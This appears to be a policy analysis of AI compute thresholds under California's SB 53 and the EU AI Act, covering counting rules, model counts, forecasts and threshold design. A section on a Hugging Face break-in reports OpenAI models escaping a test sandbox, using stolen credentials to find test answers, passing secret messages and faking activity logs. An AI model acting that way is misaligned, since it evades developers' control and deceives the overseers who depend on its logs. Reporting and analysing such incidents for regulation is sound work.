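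Suppose the base model were slightly smaller, with 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, and everything else were unchanged. The total would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 9.5 × 10^25 under SB 53's, so only the Commission's total would exceed California's threshold of 10^26. (The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the base model alone would exceed it.) The synthetic data accounts for the difference, although it is less than a tenth of the Commission's total and well within the 30% error that the Commission allows.

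Adding the teacher's computation nearly triples the total, a much larger change than any other choice makes. Two companies that use the same teacher would each add the same 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would exceed the threshold. This would close the gap that worries Curl, but the total would no longer measure how much computation went into the model itself. Developers would also need information about the teacher that they usually can't get when distilling a rival's model.

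### Fine-tuning someone else's open model

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so other companies can download a model and train it further. Curl asks whether such a company must count the original developer's compute as well as its own. His example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the original compute counts and the total is above 10^26 operations, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. Its revenue would then put it under the stricter duties for large developers, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

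The example works only if the Qwen model is already close to the threshold. Fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to pretraining compute, so the original model must have used about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check this.

Airbnb could raise a defence under SB 53 that Curl does not discuss. The law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and Airbnb did not use the chips on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen. On this reading, a company that fine-tunes an open model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. However, the same definition also refers to the counting rule, which includes the original training run. The text supports both readings, but the words "the person has used" would have little purpose if other companies'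 computation counted too.

Curl says that under the narrower reading, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build on open models and offer products near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl suggests counting the original model's compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb, though it is less clear whether it would cover a company like Cursor. The article proposes that California's Department of Technology make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

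Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The limit is set as a fraction of the original's compute because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

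The compute used to modify Airbnb's customer-service model would almost certainly stay below a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects few modifications to pass that limit for now and describes the rule as forward-looking.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $4.6 million of computing at $2 per H100-hour. For other general-purpose models, it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $46,000. This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose an open model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, but if it couldn't find out or estimate the figure, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much.

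The one-third rule also makes the outcome depend on who does the further training. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If its provider trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 1.15 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission, even if the model is already on the market. If another company does the same training, it uses only 28% of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become a provider, and the original provider doesn't have to count that compute. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

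### More computation for each answer

A trained model can use very different amounts of computation on the same task. It can reason at greater length, start again after a mistake, or make several attempts in parallel. None of this changes the model's parameters, so its training total stays the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect in 2026 by giving AI agents different token budgets for the same tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens, the improvement was about 22%.

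AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, a twentyfold increase in tokens, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raised the horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, models finished only when AISI allowed them at least 30 million tokens.

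These gains take very little computation next to training. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, 50 million tokens require:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is one part in 2.5 million of the 10^26 threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in about 28 hours, for $56 at $2 an hour. (The calculation applies the usual rule of two operations per parameter to every token, so it is only approximate.)

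Larger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. These tasks include cyberattacks, one of the risks that SB 53 covers.

### Whether inference should count

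The case for counting inference is that the training total leaves out a growing part of what a model can do. The same model can manage a 2-hour task or a 14-hour task depending on its token budget, but its training FLOP count doesn't change. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones did. AISI found that for models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer could also stay just under 10^26 FLOP in training and make up part of the difference with longer reasoning. As tokens get cheaper, more users can afford the larger budgets, even years after the developer calculated the training total.

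But adding up all the inference a model performs would mostly measure its popularity. The example model would reach 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million tasks of 50 million tokens each. A mediocre chatbot with enough users would pass the threshold, while a more capable model with few users would not. A developer also couldn't know the total before release, when the EU and California want the developer to assess the risks.

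A rule could instead count the inference used on a single task. That would remove the effect of popularity, but someone would have to choose how much inference to allow, and there is no obvious maximum. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model was still making progress with up to 1 billion tokens. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit how much inference others use. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because the companies that build on a model decide how to use inference techniques, while the thresholds apply to the model's developer.

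The objections to adding inference to the training total are stronger than the arguments for it. AISI's results support testing models with large inference budgets more than they support changing the total, because even a perfect FLOP count would not show where a model's performance levels off.

Inference before release may count toward a model's total, because it often produces training data. Even after release, inference can be hard to separate from producing training data. When a model writes a program for a customer, the computation is inference and adds nothing to that model's total. But if the developer later trains a new model on that program, the Commission's rule on private synthetic data would seem to add the computation used to write it to the new model's total.

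## Which models and incidents the thresholds caught and missed

How a developer counts operations matters most for models close to a threshold, and by mid-2025 several were close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular open models, and found 33 trained with at least that much compute. Five were within 10% of the threshold. Inflection had reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, a total that would not trigger the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which applies only above that figure.

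### How many models exceed each threshold

The count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure, but judged from the quality of the product and the developer's resources that the total was probably above the threshold. Another 22 models probably fell short, but Epoch AI could not rule them out, so the true number may have been as high as 55.

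Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute to train it, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI made a judgement call and rounded this up to 10^25 because the model did better on benchmarks than Inflection-2. Better benchmark results are weak evidence of more training compute, because a newer model can do better with less.

Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and was fairly confident. It estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but gave a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it could be on either side of California's threshold. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, although the ranges for its cluster and training time imply at least 1.2 × 10^26.

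Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reported in May 2026 that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP had more than doubled, and credited Epoch AI. A companion brief, *Epoch AI May 2026*, lists 12 models on 20 April and more than 30 on 2 May. Epoch AI had already listed 33 in summer 2025, so developers can't have added 18 or more in those twelve days. The 12 probably came from a narrower list. Both briefs also say frontier training compute grows 44× a year, almost nine times the rate Epoch AI gives.

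### What forecasters expected

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI computation would grow at a median rate of 4.1× a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes.

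That last step has the most influence on the counts. In the data from 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received about ten times as much computation in total, so each tenfold band of size held roughly the same number of models. If the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models in each band is

ln 10 ÷ s

The median value of s in the forecast is about 16%, which implies about 14 models a year (2.3 ÷ 0.16) in the band just below the largest run. The full simulation produces a median of 14 to 16.

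The largest training run moves further above a fixed threshold every year. If the size of that run grows fourfold in a year, the gap widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude, so about nine more models cross the threshold than in the year before. The median forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold follows this pattern, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 (90% interval) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
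|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. The 2027 figure would be about 10 if investment in large clusters levelled off, and about 80 if it boomed. Its median for the end of 2026 is close to the earlier forecast's 24, but both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

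Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. The test was easy to pass because they had fitted the method to those same years. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest training run to the estimate for GPT-4o.

There seems to be no full count for late 2026, so only a rough comparison is possible. The forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold looks reasonable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives an average of about two new models a month above that threshold during 2024. At that pace, the count would have risen from 33 in mid-2025 to 45 by the end of that year, matching the median forecast, and would reach 69 by the end of 2026, a little below the median forecast for that date.

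The forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP looks high. Public evidence supports three fairly well: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips would have passed 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at 40% utilisation. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 may also have passed it. That makes five at most, while the forecast interval for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Named cases understate the total because developers disclose so little, so seven or more unidentified models could exist. But the forecast was also based on released models keeping the same share of all AI computation through 2026. If developers have moved chips towards experiments and serving users, fewer models will have passed the threshold.

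Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator has to deal with. Kumar and Manning note that some models above 10^25 FLOP are available only in China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose under the AI Act. Both would lower the EU's number. Epoch AI, however, counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, as one model because they share a pretraining run. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model as well as for a new one, so one training run can lead to several filings.

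The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of them.

### Anthropic's models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier. McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not say which computation the figure includes.

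An outside estimate from Epoch AI had put Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scaling that up by the fivefold annual trend gives about 7.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's best model a year later, at least 7.5 times the total for the models McCandlish described. Either the Opus 4 estimate was too high, or Anthropic stopped following the trend, or its best model of 2026 was an exception to McCandlish's "most".

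Estimates from benchmark scores would probably have been wrong in the same direction. When Epoch AI hid the known compute totals of several models and estimated them from their scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Those models were from about the same period as the ones used to fit the curve relating scores to compute. For a 2026 model, the curve would also not account for a year or more of improvements in methods.

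Anthropic had enough chips for larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 hours at 40% utilisation. Anyone who estimated the size of Anthropic's models from the number of chips it had would have been badly wrong.

The statement fits the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved more than fivefold in a year, a developer could match Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with less than 10^26 FLOP a year later. Estimates that combine many benchmarks are that high, but most estimates based on a fixed loss are lower. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models when it came out.

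How California's law affects Anthropic depends on whether the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it has, it must publish a safety framework, but its models below the threshold are exempt from transparency reports and incident reporting, as a distilled student model would be, even if they are among the most capable on the market. If it hasn't and doesn't intend to, none of the law's duties for frontier developers apply to it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, already exceeded it, so the AI Act probably covers 2026's frontier models.

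Legislators deliberately excluded foundation models below the compute threshold from SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exclusion among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Another change raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

McCandlish's statement isn't enough to determine which Claude models fall under SB 53, because it doesn't include the method used to count compute. If the figure covers only pretraining, a model reported as below 10^26 could be above it under the law's counting method. Outsiders can't check the claim without compute totals. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the figure, since it was campaigning for a lower threshold, though a lower threshold would put more of its own models under regulation.

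### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed rules that would cover large developers' models of 10^25 FLOP or more. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems, and that well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times the proposed threshold.

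The hundredfold gap is on the high side. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated, Grok 4's, is 50 times the proposed threshold. GPT-6 Astra may have reached 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, but OpenAI has published too little to tell. If some frontier Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they were less than ten times the threshold. The hundredfold figure fairly describes the very largest runs but not all the best models, which presumably matter more for a safety rule.

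Anthropic's side responds to the concern about small firms by saying that the proposal covers only large developers. If a model has to meet both tests, developer size and training compute, then lowering the compute threshold adds only models from companies that are already large. This argument would fail if meeting either test were enough, or if the cut-off for a large developer were low.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models from 12 developers included six from three start-ups, Inflection, Mistral and China's Zhipu, all between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 based only on compute would have covered these start-ups, as Sacks fears. Adding a $500 million revenue condition like California's would probably have exempted them. It would still have covered Meta, Nvidia and Google, which had far more revenue but no model above 10^26 on the list.

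Training cost also limits who the thresholds could catch. At late-2026 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $12 million to $31 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford but very few independent developers can. Independent developers would come under the rules mainly if the law counted an open model's original training compute toward the total of whoever fine-tunes it. Curl found SB 53 ambiguous on this point.

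New duties could still hurt small firms they don't cover, by making large companies slower or less willing to release the open models those firms build on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B are two such models, both trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Sacks's objection is more persuasive as a claim about this indirect effect than as a claim that the rules would cover small firms directly.

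### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped their isolated environment through a software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to the test.

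SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 has more than one threshold, and Snow could have meant either the level of harm that makes an incident reportable or the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model.

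KQED attributes the gap to the definition of harm and to an exclusion for safety evaluations. According to the National Law Review's summary, the definition has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone gains access to a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by mass casualties or very large damage. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or harm on that scale from the break-in.

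The case is closer under the fourth part, which requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. Mission Local reports that an investigation by METR, a research nonprofit, found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception of the developer. This part of the definition has an exception for tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply.

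The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is harder to show. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings in late August, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. The emergency office later told Mission Local only that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

McCandlish instead says that California's own review blamed the compute threshold. That explanation is legally possible because each part of the definition concerns a frontier model. If both of OpenAI's models were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, SB 53 would not have required a report, however much damage they did. KQED gives no training total for either model. OpenAI's fleet could have performed 10^26 FLOP in less than two days, but Anthropic's case shows that a company with a large fleet does not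 necessarily do large training runs.

A remark at the hearing by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, may support McCandlish. She called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the threat level that requires an incident report. The remark fits the compute threshold at least as well, because a company can meet that threshold before the kind of incident that a harm threshold requires. If she meant compute, she was repeating the Brookings claim that no model had passed 10^26 FLOP by September 2025, which Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 contradict.

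The two explanations lead to different amendments. The next table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under each amendment, depending on how much compute the models had used.

| Change to SB 53 | Models above 10^26 | Models between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | only if the deception clause applied | no |
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 | only if the deception clause applied | only if the deception clause applied |
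| Make break-ins at other companies reportable, including during tests | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes |

Unless the deception clause applied, the break-in fell outside the definition of an incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not have brought it into the reporting system. The models may also have been below the threshold, in which case changing the definition alone would not have been enough either.

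State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 had the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53, plus a $100 million cost condition. If the threshold kept the models out of SB 53, it would also have kept them out of SB 1047. The agency that could have changed the threshold would have had until January 2027 to issue its first regulations, so a lower threshold by July 2026 was unlikely. Wiener's belief is easier to defend if the models were above the threshold and the problem was SB 53's definition.

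Although no report was mandatory, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 incidents in which the state alleges the company lost control of its models, including the Hugging Face break-in (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). In August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

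### What California recommended

The review that McCandlish refers to is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November. The agency wrote it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The announcement by the Governor of California lists its main recommendations:

- baseline safety standards set by the state for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
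- wider reporting of safety incidents
- verified procedures for containing and shutting down a model, which the state could invoke at once if a system became dangerous
- limits, at the state's discretion, on AI that designs its own successors

None of these is a new compute figure, and the list doesn't explain why the Hugging Face break-in went unreported, so it doesn't confirm McCandlish's account of the review. The state seems to want both wider incident reporting and standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting is the remedy one would expect if the definition was at fault. The standards are closer to a remedy for a faulty compute threshold, because they would apply to developers regardless of the size of their training runs.

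A compute threshold could still matter under these proposals, because the announcement also calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and a law would have to define which models those are. Testing during training would need a definition that applies before the model's total training compute is known. SB 53 addresses this by covering developers that intend to pass 10^26 operations, but that approach would miss a developer that plans a highly capable model below that threshold.

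The proposals will become binding only if the legislature enacts them, as with the Department of Technology's separate recommendations on the compute line.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the proposals before it differ in what they would regulate and how they would treat state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released by June. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Trahan published an updated version of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

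With a federal floor, states could keep stricter rules. If Congress set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, their models above that threshold would be regulated even if they fell below California's 10^26 line. California's line would then determine only which models are subject to the state's additional duties. If a federal law replaced state rules, only the federal definition would apply.

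Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, has called for a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. Such a rule would depend on how a developer trains a model, so it could cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and leave out one trained with 5 × 10^26 if only the smaller one was trained with reinforcement learning.

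## Arguments for keeping, moving or replacing FLOP thresholds

Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold, and Khanna wants to regulate a method of training instead. Both proposals involve an older argument about whether the size of a training run is a good reason to single out a model. Heim and Koessler argue that it is, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), in which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

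Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them as a first filter, a more limited role than critics sometimes suppose. Developers would have to report and test any model above the threshold, and the safeguards it needs would depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

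### The case for a first filter

Defenders of FLOP thresholds choose compute mainly because it correlates with capability. More training compute brings lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tests. Hooker argues that this relationship is weakening. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, an open model that has only 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM, an older open model, but easily outperforms it. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found that a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. She attributes this to better data and training methods.

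These comparisons count parameters, which can exaggerate the difference in compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as one with 180 billion parameters and 670 billion tokens. But later evidence supports Hooker's objection. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP and many used far less. Some of those models were at the frontier, which makes them a stronger example than any Hooker had in 2024. Compute is still a fair guide to which of one developer's models from the same year is more capable, but it is a poor guide across developers and years.

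Hooker also argues that nobody can justify a particular number, because nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The law-journal article accepts that abilities are unpredictable but argues that this supports having a threshold. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. If a dangerous ability can arrive without warning, someone should test each much larger model before its release. That is a good argument for a cheap duty to report and test, even at a roughly chosen threshold, but it would not justify an expensive duty there.

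The harms Hooker documents, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, already occur in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler would keep most AI rules independent of compute and use thresholds only for risks of large-scale harm. In principle, the compute-independent rules could cover the harms from smaller models, but this doesn't resolve Hooker's concern that governments have few technical staff, and that those who study the largest models have less time for the many smaller ones in use. She asks governments to say which future risks justify focusing on the largest models.

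The best argument for measuring compute may be that developers can calculate it before a run starts, when they don't yet know how capable the finished model will be. But Hooker points out that the total leaves out much of what happens after the run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because fine-tuning used so little compute and developers repeated it so often. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. On those figures, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold.

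In principle, a cloud company can provide an outside check by confirming how much computation a customer used, without learning how the model works. This helps less with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which have many chips of their own. Chip-hours also don't show which of a company's many runs went into which model.

Hooker warned that vague counting rules would encourage developers to exploit them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler reply that the obvious way to get under a compute threshold is to use less compute, which makes the model worse. That reply works for pretraining but works poorly for distillation, because the compute used to train the teacher model isn't counted toward the student's total.

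Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers without the law having to define "small". At late-2026 prices, 10^26 FLOP costs $120 million or more, so no developer would use that much by accident. Whether this protection lasts depends on how prices and training methods change while the legal threshold stays fixed.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts in two directions

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability three years later is:

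10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At 6× a year, it is 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. By October 2026, then, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2023 with 4% of the threshold, or with less than half a percent. At $2 per H100-hour, those runs cost about $5 million and $640,000. (Small runs may have gained less from new methods than large ones, so the true figures could be higher.)

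A regulator worried about a specific danger, such as a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, has to lower the threshold as the compute needed to train such a model falls. The ability does just as much harm when it takes less compute, and more people can then afford to train a model that has it.

Growing budgets have the opposite effect, because a fixed threshold covers developers further behind the leaders each year. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run had used five times the compute of a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. With the compute of the largest runs growing 5× a year, such a model was one year behind. If that rate continued, the largest runs would reach 6 × 10^28 FLOP by July 2028, and a model at the threshold would be four years behind.

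A regulator learns little about new dangers from models that cross the threshold late, because larger models will already have been in use for years. Heim and Koessler note that cheaper hardware and better algorithms also let developers with fewer resources cross it, which makes the duties more burdensome and oversight more expensive. A regulator who wants to detect abilities early, when no previous model has had them, should therefore raise the threshold.

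The next table shows what the 10^26 threshold of October 2023 would have become by October 2026 if officials had adjusted it for a single purpose.

| Purpose | What officials hold constant | Assumption | Threshold in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every model with a given dangerous ability | capability | efficiency improves 6× a year | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Same | capability | efficiency improves 3× a year | 3.7 × 10^24 |
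| Spare developers with small budgets | cost of the run | price-performance improves 1.49× a year | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Watch the frontier | five times the largest known run | GPT-4 in 2023, Grok 4 in 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Same | ratio to the largest run | largest run grows 5× a year | 1.25 × 10^28 |

A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to track the frontier has to rise as the largest runs grow. If efficiency improves 3× a year and the largest runs grow 5× a year, two thresholds that start at the same number will be about 3,400 times apart after three years, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. A law could use two thresholds, with light duties above the falling one and heavier duties above the rising one. The EU already has two, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but neither adjusts automatically.

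Some reasons to change a threshold are unrelated to the growth of compute. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if experience showed that models just above it pose little risk. They would also consider how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, and how well society can cope with an attack.

One argument for concentrating on the frontier, suggested in the law-journal article, is that developers there can discover a dangerous ability, and help to prepare defences, before it spreads. The time available depends on how fast the cost of matching a model falls. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.49×, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, and a $140 million run costs $1.4 million after about three years. If algorithms improve 6× a year, the same fall takes just over two years. A regulator who keeps raising the threshold is relying on the defences being ready by then.

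### Thresholds that move

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP, but much harder to measure. It is also harder to estimate in advance, because a developer knows how many chips it will use but can measure the gain from its new methods only by comparing them with old ones. The choice of benchmark can change the estimate severalfold, so a developer near the threshold would choose one that keeps its model below it. To challenge that choice, a regulator would need to see the company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

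A legislature could avoid measuring each model by lowering an ordinary FLOP threshold on a schedule. If the threshold fell by a factor of 3 each year, 10^26 FLOP would become 4.1 × 10^23 after five years. Developers would know every future threshold in advance, and counting FLOP would be no harder than now. But a schedule assumes that all developers improve at the same pace, even though some need up to 61 times as much compute as others at any one time to reach the same capability. After five years, the threshold would also cover training runs that cost about $570,000, which a university might well pay for.

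Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile threshold changes as the field does, but it also depends on which models are counted. If the rule covers the top 5% of 200 models, it covers 10. If developers then release another 200 small models, the top 5% becomes 20, and ten more models come under the rule only because the small ones were released.

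Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run avoids that problem, but it allows one company's training run to end coverage of its rivals' models. At a tenth of the largest run, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If one company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and rivals' models that were covered the day before would no longer be covered. The regulator's workload would still be steady, since Kumar and Manning forecast about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

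Either version makes it hard for a developer to plan a run, because nobody knows the year's percentile until the year is over and the largest run may be secret. An agency could collect compute totals in confidence and publish one threshold each January, based on the previous year's runs. Developers would have fair notice, and the threshold would be at most a year out of date, a big improvement on one set in 2023. A relative threshold would still miss dangerous models trained with much less compute than frontier models. It would also always cover some developer, even if every model on the market were harmless.

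### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is the easiest trigger to apply because accountants already measure it and a company knows last year's figure before it starts a training run. However, a revenue threshold would miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. It would also have to be combined with some measure of AI development, so that it doesn't cover large companies in other industries, such as supermarkets.

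A threshold for spending on AI research could replace both conditions. A developer that spends $140 million on a final training run probably spends at least $300 million more on experiments and other development. A threshold of $400 million a year in research compute would therefore cover developers of roughly the size that 10^26 FLOP covers now. It would also cover Anthropic, however much compute it used to train each model. At $2 an hour, the company's fleet at the end of 2025 would rent for about $21 billion a year, so using even a twentieth of it for research would amount to about $1 billion a year.

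With a spending test, nobody has to decide whether a teacher model or discarded synthetic data counts towards a compute total. But companies would have a reason to book research spending as customer service, or to move it into a joint venture. A rise in chip rents would also push firms over the threshold without any change in their research, and better algorithms would let others do more for the same money. Because a company's spending doesn't show which of its models needs testing, a spending test suits duties that apply to the whole company, such as protecting model weights and reporting incidents.

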